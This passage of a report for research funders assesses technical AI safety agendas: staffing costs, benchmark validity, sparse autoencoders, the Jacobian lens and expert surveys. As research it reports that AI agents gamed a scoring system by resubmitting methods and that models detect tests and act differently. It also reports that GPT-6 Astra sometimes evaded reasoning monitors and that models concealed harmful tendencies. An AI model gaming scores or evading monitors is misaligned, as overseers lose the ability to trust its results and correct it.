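Two lead researchers design the trials and decide what the results mean. Two engineers build the 80 test models and three train the autoencoders. Four investigators examine models in the blind trials, and a manager handles hiring, contracts and the talks with the company. The engineers who plant the goals can't also be investigators, because they know what the goals are.

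An assessor can check some of these numbers against the plan. Two investigators use the tools and two don't, and each pair has to examine 60 models. If training the tools takes the first five months of year 2, about 30 weeks remain, so each investigator has a week per model. If each examination takes two weeks, the team needs four more investigators for seven months, at a cost of about $580,000. The one-week estimate is a guess, since nobody has run these trials before, but the team could time a few practice examinations on the 20 models it sets aside for training the tools.

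### Two ways of counting the field

In September 2025, the equivalent of about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations known for it. This figure is the sum of staff estimates for each organisation, based mostly on their websites. By the same method, the field had grown by about 21 percent a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 750 full-time equivalents by September 2026.

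The total is probably too low. It leaves out researchers who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as doing so, including many in universities and in China. The list gives one Berkeley group 10 people, but a member of the group thought 18 was closer. Other errors inflate the total. The list includes one organisation twice, with 10 people and then 40, and counts some staff who do other work.

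The list's biggest gap may be inside the AI companies. It counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names 13 safety teams at Anthropic alone, and 40 people would be only about three per team.

Arb Research counted researchers by subject instead of by employer. Its reviewers sorted a year of papers and posts into agendas and estimated how many full-time researchers most agendas had. They used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and were not specialists in most of the subjects. Their website has separate pages for some agendas, including *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) and *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025).

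| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (training current models to behave better) | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering (working out a model's internal algorithms) | 100–200 |
| Safeguards that detect and block harmful outputs | More than 100 |
| Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability (using simple tools on specific safety problems) | 30–60 |
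| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Control (getting useful work from models that may be hostile) | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization (supervising strong models with weaker ones) | 2–20 |

The number of people working on iterative alignment depends heavily on how it is defined. Arb Research includes the teams at most AI companies that train a finished model to behave well. It puts their number at over 500, but qualifies this with "in some sense". Someone who regards this work as ordinary product development would leave most of them out.

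The two methods also give different numbers for interpretability. The list of organisations assigns each organisation to one subject, which puts about 120 people in interpretability. That count includes all 40 people at Anthropic and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind. Seven of Arb Research's interpretability agendas add up to between 230 and 510 people. Some of the difference may come from counting people more than once. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, for example, appears under sparse coding, comparisons of models before and after training, and work on models' personalities.

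The ranges are often too wide to support a decision. Ten new researchers would triple the control agenda if it has five people now, but enlarge it by only a fifth if it has 50. Still, even a rough count by subject is more useful than the total to someone assessing the invented programme. Twelve people are about 2 percent of the total of 620, but 12 to 24 percent of the people working on sparse coding.

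### Entrants and leads

An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of researchers in the 2025 count. If that count keeps growing by 21 percent a year, there will be about 130 new posts annually, or one for every 15 to 19 fellows. The true ratio of fellows to posts is lower, because some people do more than one fellowship and others go into policy work or to employers the count misses. Even so, the programme should have no trouble finding applicants for its junior posts.

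Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and some still leave places empty. This may be partly because fellows normally work under experienced researchers, whose time is limited. A mentor who spends three hours a week on each fellow would need 30 hours a week for ten fellows. More money can pay for more fellows immediately, but training more mentors takes years.

"Experienced" is also a relative term in a field this young. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used 28 recruited researchers as a human baseline for AI agents. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on a relevant problem. They averaged 2.5 years of experience, which is shorter than the invented programme.

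Chen and colleagues paid these researchers $150 an hour, which would come to $300,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours, before office costs and benefits. This suggests that the programme's figure of $250,000 isn't generous, though it doesn't prove that the figure is too low, because short contracts usually pay more per hour than permanent jobs.

The average of $250,000 a year could be much too low for the two leads. They could instead work for AI companies, which can offer shares as well as a salary. Anthropic spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, so doubling one researcher's pay would hardly affect its budget. If each lead costs the programme $600,000 a year, the total rises by $2.1 million. An assessor should ask whether the leads have already agreed to join and at what salary, because an average for the whole team doesn't show that these two posts are the most likely to go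 over budget.

### When every plan needs the same people

The programme's two leads and three autoencoder engineers all need experience of sparse coding. Hiring five of the 50 to 100 people in the field seems reasonable, but ten similar programmes would need 50, which is at least half of the field and possibly all of it.

Project leads would run out sooner. If one in five sparse-coding researchers could run a large project, there are 10 to 20 possible leads, and ten programmes would need 20. Because each programme needs only two, the problem might not be visible when proposals are assessed separately. Builders of space instruments had the same problem when several missions placed orders at once.

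Most of these researchers also have jobs already. A programme that hires two leads from another safety group slows that group's work, and the funder may be paying for both. Some of the $10 million then pays for moving research between groups without adding to the field's total.

The pool of researchers can grow somewhat. Good engineers from ordinary machine learning can learn to train autoencoders, and higher pay would attract more of them. This would increase the supply of engineers within months, but newcomers will probably take longer to learn which experiments are worth doing.

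An assessor comparing several agendas should add up their staffing plans by role and starting date, and check whether the same names appear in more than one. If the plans require more researchers than are available, the funder can stagger the programmes or accept that some will start late.

### If the leads arrive six months late

Suppose the programme hires everyone else on time but its two leads start six months late. Twelve people cost $250,000 a month, so by Aerospace's method the delay costs $1.5 million. The programme saves $250,000 by not paying the leads until they arrive, so the net extra cost is $1.25 million, which would raise the cost of staff from $9 million to $10.25 million.

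This assumes that the other ten get nothing useful done while they wait. If they work at half speed, the programme finishes three months late and costs an extra $0.5 million. They might do better, since engineers can set up software without much guidance, or worse, if the leads arrive and want to redesign the test models.

The team could also keep to its original end date. It would spend $250,000 less than planned, but the leads would have only six months before the first decision point. The cheapest solution is to hire the leads first and the others once the leads have started. This still delays the answer by six months, but the funder doesn't pay ten people during the delay.

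### What AI researchers can already do

All of these figures are based on people doing the work. Chen and colleagues tested AI agents to see how much of one kind of alignment research they can do instead. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its Claude Opus 4.8 model.

The agents tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery of the user and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours inventing and testing training methods. They shared results and could build on each other's code. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200 chip.

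A separate program scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks and combined the scores so that a method got no credit unless it improved every one. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A monitoring system read their code before each run.

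For every fault, the leading method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In seven of the ten cases, Chen and colleagues could compare the agents with human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

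The humans were at a large disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is inflated by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because of the first problem, and they warn about the second. More surprisingly, 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which agents chose their own direction.

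The difference in cost is too large for these problems to explain. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not including the chips. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

### The same model without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a harder task. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities of language models and the other about detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and time on rented chips to produce its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

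They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faults in their computing setup and run hundreds of experiments. The only engineering help they received was when the organisers fixed one software bug. Their failures were mostly errors of judgement, although nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

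One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. They asked other AI systems for reviews, which pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

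Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, so the failures are less likely to come from a fault in one company's model. They plan to try newer models, which may not fail in the same way.

The studies set different standards, since beating an untested idea is easier than writing a good conference paper. But having a score probably matters more. Chen's agents could tell from the score within an hour or so whether a method had worked, and then try another. For an open question, someone first has to decide what would count as working.

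### What this does to the staffing plan

The invented programme includes both kinds of work. Building models with planted goals suits AI agents because the team can measure whether a goal survives safety training. Training autoencoders suits them too, since it is mostly engineering. But agents with the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found couldn't be trusted to decide whether a planted goal is a fair substitute for a natural one, or what to do after an inconclusive trial.

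Suppose AI lets two engineers do the work of five. The programme would save $2.25 million in staff costs over three years but would have to pay for the AI. Ten agents running day and night at $4 an hour would cost about $1.05 million over the same period, for a net saving of $1.2 million. If each engineer instead used $2,400 of AI a day, like the median OpenAI researcher in October 2026, the AI would cost about $3.3 million, more than it saved. The $2,400 figure uses list prices and comes from a company that sells the product, so most teams would probably spend less. An assessor who cuts posts from a budget should still add the cost of whatever replaces them.

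Someone also has to check the agents' work. Chen's agents produced 1,601 methods. If a researcher spent an hour on each at $150 an hour, the checking would cost about $240,000, far more than running the agents. Chen and colleagues used AI for most of the checking. Their monitors caught cheating in 39 cases, usually an agent resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues note that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might have cheated more without being caught.

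Checking is hardest where there is no reliable score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside the possibilities that AI agents sabotage the research or find no solution. They argue that honest agents could still make systematic errors that neither the agents nor human reviewers notice. They think this is likely because alignment includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard for people to judge. Such errors are more dangerous than finding no solution, because a team that doesn't know it has failed may deploy an unsafe system.

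Even ordinary checking limits how much time AI can save. If engineering takes 60 of every 100 days of work and AI does it ten times faster, the total falls to 46 days. If checking the results adds 20 days, the total rises to 66, which makes the team only about one and a half times as fast as before.

Those 20 days would fall mostly on the leads. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because each review took days of an expert's time. An assessor who expects AI to replace some of the programme's engineers should therefore keep both leads in the budget, and may need to add a third to check the agents' work. A third lead, if the team can find one, would cost $750,000 over three years at the assumed rate.

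## What counts as evidence that an agenda is making progress?

An agenda's past progress is probably the best guide to how tractable it is, but progress in alignment is easy to claim. Nearly every paper reports an improvement on something, and AI agents can now produce hundreds of scored methods within days. An assessor can test a claimed advance by asking four questions:

1. Does the measure track the safety goal?
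2. Is the gain bigger than more capable models would bring by themselves?
3. Have outsiders reproduced it?
4. Does it hold on larger or newer models?

### Scores that don't measure safety

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Sometimes the rule rewards something other than what the benchmark's name suggests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe scores

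2p ÷ (1 + p)

In R-Judge, p is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. An agent can get a good score by refusing the task or by being too weak to finish it, and the score doesn't separate the two. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm, but it was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge.

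According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are increasingly likely to detect that they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. A better score might therefore only mean that the model has become better at detecting tests.

An assessor can catch some of these problems by identifying a useless or unsafe system that would score well and then running it, which takes a single line of code for R-Judge.

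### Gains that come free with better models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the second question. It combined 12 benchmarks of general ability into one capability score per model, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. It then ranked 26 chat models by capability and by their scores on various safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

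| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in scalable oversight experiments) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
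| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks on safety rules | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are effectively capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem, and that companies could present improvements in capability as progress on safety.

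A high correlation with capability suggests that the score will rise anyway as companies build better models, so a funder gets little by paying for it, even if the property is important. Neglected problems are more likely to be in the bottom rows of the table, where things get worse as models become more capable. A low correlation proves little by itself, since a benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

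The simplest way to separate a method's contribution from the model's is to compare results with and without the method on the same model. Suppose a method detects 50 percent of false answers on last year's model and 70 percent on this year's. If simply asking this year's model detects 65 percent, the method adds only 5 percentage points.

Researchers on scalable oversight could use this point to answer Ren and colleagues, who dismissed much of their work as repackaged capability research. An oversight experiment can keep the models fixed and test whether a weaker judge does better with help. A correlation across different models doesn't show that such an experiment is worthless. Ren and colleagues reply that norms of this kind have historically been weak, because once a score becomes popular, developers raise it in the easiest way.

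The choice of score matters when measuring a model's confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. It is the sum of an error in confidence and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. When Ren and colleagues used a measure based only on the error in confidence, the correlation fell to 20 percent.

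### What later studies added

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in R-Judge. Models' F1 scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested nine models instead of 20, so an assessor should distrust a correlation based on a handful of models. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory.

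In the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. For example, one question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

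The format of a test also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that used an AI system to judge free-form answers produced more similar rankings than benchmarks on the same subject did. If researchers working on an agenda report gains on three benchmarks with similar AI judges, an assessor shouldn't count those gains as three independent pieces of evidence.

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as proof of bad tests, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. The whole exercise took about 1,050 H200 GPU-hours. That would cost about $4,700 at the $4.50 an hour used earlier for an H100, and somewhat more for the newer H200, so cost is not a good reason to skip this check.

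Some organisations now report safety separately from capability. The Center for AI Safety publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests of dangerous behaviour, including whether a model lies deliberately under pressure (described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*). The average doesn't show which of the six results has changed, and an agenda usually claims to improve only one.

### Sparse autoencoders: the promise

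Sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tools in the invented programme, have one of the best-documented records in alignment. Researchers hoped the features these networks isolate would be the concepts a model uses.

By 2024 many autoencoder features looked like recognisable concepts, and large teams had committed to the approach. At one point Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its two main goals as studying the basic science of autoencoders and scaling them to larger models. In May 2024 Anthropic published a major paper applying autoencoders to one of its Claude models.

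*EIS XIII* (2024), a critique of that paper, scored it against predictions the critic had made beforehand, each with a probability. The score was the number of predicted results the paper achieved minus the number expected, which is the sum of all the probabilities. It came to −0.74, slightly below expectations. The critique's more serious complaint was that the paper offered hand-picked examples and didn't show that autoencoders could compete with other tools at finding and fixing faults.

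In mid-2024, a fair assessor would have said that autoencoders found real structure in models and deserved a practical test. There was little evidence yet that they were better than cheaper methods, and a funder could have paid to compare the two before paying for larger autoencoders.

### The practical tests of 2025

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison, using Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope autoencoders. The task was to detect prompts in which a user wanted help with something harmful, including prompts disguised to get around the model's safety training.

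The rival method was a linear probe. It multiplies each of the model's internal numbers at one layer by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, which takes very little compute. Smith and colleagues trained both methods on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with disguises that were not in the training data. They expected autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw numbers.

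Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the autoencoder features. It scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

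The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A detector could therefore have succeeded by checking for question marks. The team removed this and similar clues, which also helped the probe.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes under difficult conditions on a wider range of data. Autoencoders outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods were also about as good at exposing flaws in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team called these results "substantially more negative" than its earlier ones. Researchers had compared autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations, but the team warned that this measure might not predict usefulness.

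Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both studies, so the two are less independent than they seem. But Smith and colleagues also cited negative results from other groups that had used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Google DeepMind's team decided to deprioritise fundamental autoencoder research. It kept using autoencoders to explore strange behaviour, but speculated that the field had overinvested in them.

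At this point a fair assessor would have given a lower rating to any agenda that needed autoencoders to detect something researchers could already label. It was still unclear whether autoencoders were useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to label, because a linear probe can't be trained to detect a problem without labelled examples of it.

### What came after

Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) that the team now preferred work it could check on today's models, using measurable tasks connected to a safety goal. He cited an Anthropic study in which a simple way of adjusting a model's internal numbers worked better than more complex ones.

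Later evidence then weakened the case that autoencoders find a model's true concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features, in which the autoencoders reproduced 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 9 percent of the features. On real models, autoencoders partly fixed at random values matched fully trained ones on interpretability. A score that does not distinguish between the two fails the first of the four tests, and some of the early optimism had rested on similar scores.

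In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that a model is inclined to say, now or later, because of its internal state. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the internal numbers would affect the model's later output, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. Applying the result to the model's state at any moment gives a short list of these words.

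Some of those words would interest a safety team. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in another trained to exploit biases in the systems that scored it. During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the corresponding internal signals, the model could reveal harmful tendencies it had concealed. This result is directly relevant to the problem of models that recognise tests.

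The experiments also changed signals inside the model, rather than only labelling them. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic's researchers replaced the signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while a model read a Spanish text. When asked which language the text was in, the model said French, but it still continued the text in Spanish. The signal therefore affected what the model reported and wasn't just a by-product of the text.

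Fitting the lens also takes little compute. It requires about one backward pass through the model for each of the 8,192 numbers in a layer's list. With 500-token prompts, the invented programme would need roughly 400 GPU-hours to fit the lens to its 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 44,000 for one set of autoencoders.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It works mainly for single-token concepts, and its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise. Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. His replication is useful support because he works for a competitor and had been publicly sceptical of autoencoders, although Anthropic had invited his commentary.

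A fair assessor in late 2026 would support a blind trial of the lens, because a word like "trick" is harder to pick out from thousands of readings when researchers don't know how the model was trained. The broader interpretability agenda looks more promising than it did in 2025, but mostly because researchers changed tools. The invented programme should try the lens on some of its 20 practice models before spending the planned $600,000 or so on training autoencoders.

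### When good evidence expires

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to check that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that described this reasoning as valuable for monitoring but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the new model's reasoning was less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes escape detection, mostly in tests where OpenAI had told it to try. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall to break safety and security restrictions, and concluded that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

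In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier model. If the monitors depended on written reasoning, some of that fall could reflect weaker detection. For example, if a monitor caught 80 percent of incidents before and 40 percent now, flags would halve even if behaviour had not changed. OpenAI's other tests also favoured Astra, so part of the improvement is probably real.

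The trend may continue for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were worried about a new design used in Astra. They were less concerned about its effect on Astra than about other companies extending it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Any assessment of monitoring should therefore name the models its evidence comes from and give a date for repeating the tests.

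### Readiness levels for alignment methods

NASA rates the maturity of a technology on a standard scale of nine readiness levels, from an observed basic principle to equipment that has worked on a real mission. A shorter scale could be used for alignment methods, with a condition for passing each level.

| Level | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| 1. Testable claim | The researchers state what the method should do, on which kind of model, and what result would show that it doesn't. |
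| 2. Known answers | On new cases with a known answer, such as planted faults, the method beats chance, simple rules like "always unsafe", and randomised versions of itself. |
| 3. Useful task | On the same model, it beats the best simple method at a safety task by a margin fixed in advance. The test includes kinds of cases that the researchers didn't use in development. |
| 4. Other people and models | A group with no ties to the developers finds the same advantage on at least two other models, one of them much larger or a generation newer. |
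| 5. Real use | A company uses the method on a leading model for six months, and it catches an agreed share of the faults that a separate team plants without warning. The company repeats the test on each new model. |

The six months and the two models are arbitrary, and an assessor could reasonably change them. Rating each method for a stated purpose matters more, because a single rating can hide differences between uses. Sparse autoencoders failed at level 2 as a way of recovering a model's true features, but as detectors of harmful intent they passed level 2 and failed at level 3.

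A method's readiness level can also fall. NASA lowers the readiness level of equipment that has already flown if a new mission will use it in a different environment, and a new AI model is often a bigger change than that. A monitor that passed level 5 on one model might have to start again from level 3 on the next.

An assessor can also use the scale to estimate the cost of reaching each level. The invented programme would spend $10 million and could finish with its method at level 2, because its blind trials compare the tools only with conversation, while level 3 also requires a comparison with simple methods such as linear probes. Even with that comparison, stage 3 wouldn't satisfy level 4, because the programme's own team runs it. A funder who wants level 4 should set aside money for a second group from the start.

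### Work that can't be scored yet

A theoretical agenda may produce nothing measurable for years. Placing it at level 1 beside an empirical method that has failed every test would be misleading, so an assessor should record it as "not yet measurable" and look for other signs of progress, such as a proof that independent mathematicians have checked or later versions that rely on more realistic assumptions. A result can also be useful because it rules something out, as Nayebi's lower bound does. If none of this happens over several years, a funder has some reason to stop, although an outsider may not be able to tell whether the problem is hopeless or just hard.

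Ren and colleagues called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning safety research because verbal arguments had poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability. Their evidence counts against long chains of informal reasoning about how neural networks will behave, but it has little bearing on mathematical proofs. They also accept that speculation can help identify possible failures early.

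Their study also illustrates the main objection to any scale like this one, that it favours work that is easy to measure. They left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden faults planted in models because those areas had no well-established benchmarks, so a funder who paid only for measured progress in 2024 would have had no reason to support them. Researchers would also learn to choose convenient problems. Smith and colleagues observed that the few clear successes of autoencoders mostly involved niche or contrived tasks, such as recognising a type of search pattern used by programmers. A reward for reaching level 3 would encourage more work on such tasks.

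Funders can reduce this bias by paying people to build tests for neglected problems and by reserving part of the budget for work the scale doesn't cover. Expert reviewers would have to choose among those projects with few results to compare. Funders can't use the scale to decide how much to reserve, and a funder who thinks current methods will fail on much more capable systems could reasonably reserve more than half of the budget.

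## Can expert judgement tell us which agendas are tractable?

When an agenda has produced few results, a funder has to ask people who know the field whether more money would help. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey* (2025) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, but only 53 took part.

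### What experts thought $10 million would achieve

The respondents first chose the subjects they knew. For each area within those subjects, they said how strongly they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
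- Tractability: an additional $10 million or so over the next two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, including everything under fairness, ethics, accountability and privacy. These are the 15 areas they listed as most promising:

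| Area | Importance | Tractability | Tractability raters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 4 | 21.25 |
| 2. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 | 20.22 |
| 3. Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 | 20.19 |
| 4. Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 19.70 |
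| 5. Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 | 19.13 |
| 6. Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 | 18.59 |
| 7. Measuring groups of AI agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 | 18.35 |
| 8. Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6 | 18.29 |
| 9. Quantifying cyber threats | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4 | 18.06 |
| 10. Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4 | 18.00 |
| 11. Safety of interactions between agents | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 | 17.63 |
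| 12. How language models reason, and the limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4 | 17.50 |
| 13. Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7 | 17.50 |
| 14. Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 15 | 17.40 |
| 15. Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 | 17.00 |

Many of these are not alignment agendas. A test of hacking ability, for example, can warn a developer about a dangerous model, but it doesn't change what the model tries to do. The tractability statement also favours tests, because a team can usually build a new test within two years and measure the improvement.

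Research on alignment itself scored lower. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, averaged 3.5 for tractability. Two theoretical areas, decision theory and the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, averaged 3.2 and 3.09. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their two-year limit puts slower research at a disadvantage.

They also listed the important areas with the largest gaps between the two ratings:

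| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Secure supply chains and development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason, and the limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model parameters from theft | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Isolated and confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 |
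| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Training stronger systems with help from weaker ones | 4.00 | 3.22 |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these problems need larger programmes lasting several years. They may be right, but they didn't ask respondents about larger sums, so a low rating could mean either that a problem needs $50 million or that money can't solve it.

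### How much one rater can change

Eight of the 15 most promising areas, including four of the top five, had only three or four tractability ratings. If one of the four people who rated tests for deception had given one point less for tractability, the area's average would fall from 4.25 to 4, its score from 20.19 to 19.0, and its rank from third to fifth. The sixth area had 16 raters, so the same change would lower its score by only 0.27, but it would still drop a place because the scores are so close together.

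An average can also hide disagreement. Ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5 average 4.25, and so do ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 2. Respondents disagreed most about AI architectures that allow formal proofs of safety, the approach Großmann doubts. The 12 tractability ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on a scale that spans four points, so probably few of them were close to the average of 3.33.

The list of 15 doesn't match its stated rule for inclusion either. O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but the 11th and 12th areas on the list average below 4 on tractability. The areas ranked 16th and 19th in the full results meet the cut-off but aren't on the list.

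One recommendation is also hard to match to the ratings. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the summary on the institute's website, advises funders to support "scalable oversight tools" to make progress within two years for less than $10 million. The five areas in the survey's scalable oversight category ranked between 32nd and 69th of 76. The institute may have meant tools for monitoring agents, which ranked fourth, but a funder could easily read this as advice to fund debate research.

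A bigger problem is that many of the respondents would benefit if funders spent more on their research area. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited researchers who had written important papers in each area. These people know the work, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether they favoured their own research. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a sign of real opportunities, but it could also mean that researchers think well of their own subjects.

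The ratings are also hard to apply to a particular proposal. The invented programme's test of interpretability tools fits at least three areas. Respondents rated the tractability of validating interpretability methods at 4.00, studying misalignment in simplified models at 3.86, and analysing features and circuits inside models at 3.17. An assessor could make the programme look promising or doubtful by choosing which area to put it in. The survey also closed in March 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published the Jacobian lens.

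### Why a tractability rating isn't a cost estimate

A survey might ask experts about four problems. The first would take $1 million to advance significantly, the second $9 million and the third $30 million, and no amount of money would help with the fourth. Experts who knew this would strongly agree that $10 million is enough for the first two and strongly disagree for the others, giving ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1. A funder couldn't tell from these ratings that the second problem costs nine times as much as the first, or that more money would help with the third but not the fourth.

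The rating also combines the chance of an advance with its size, and respondents don't have to say what "significant" means. One respondent might agree because a small improvement is almost certain, and another because a breakthrough has an even chance.

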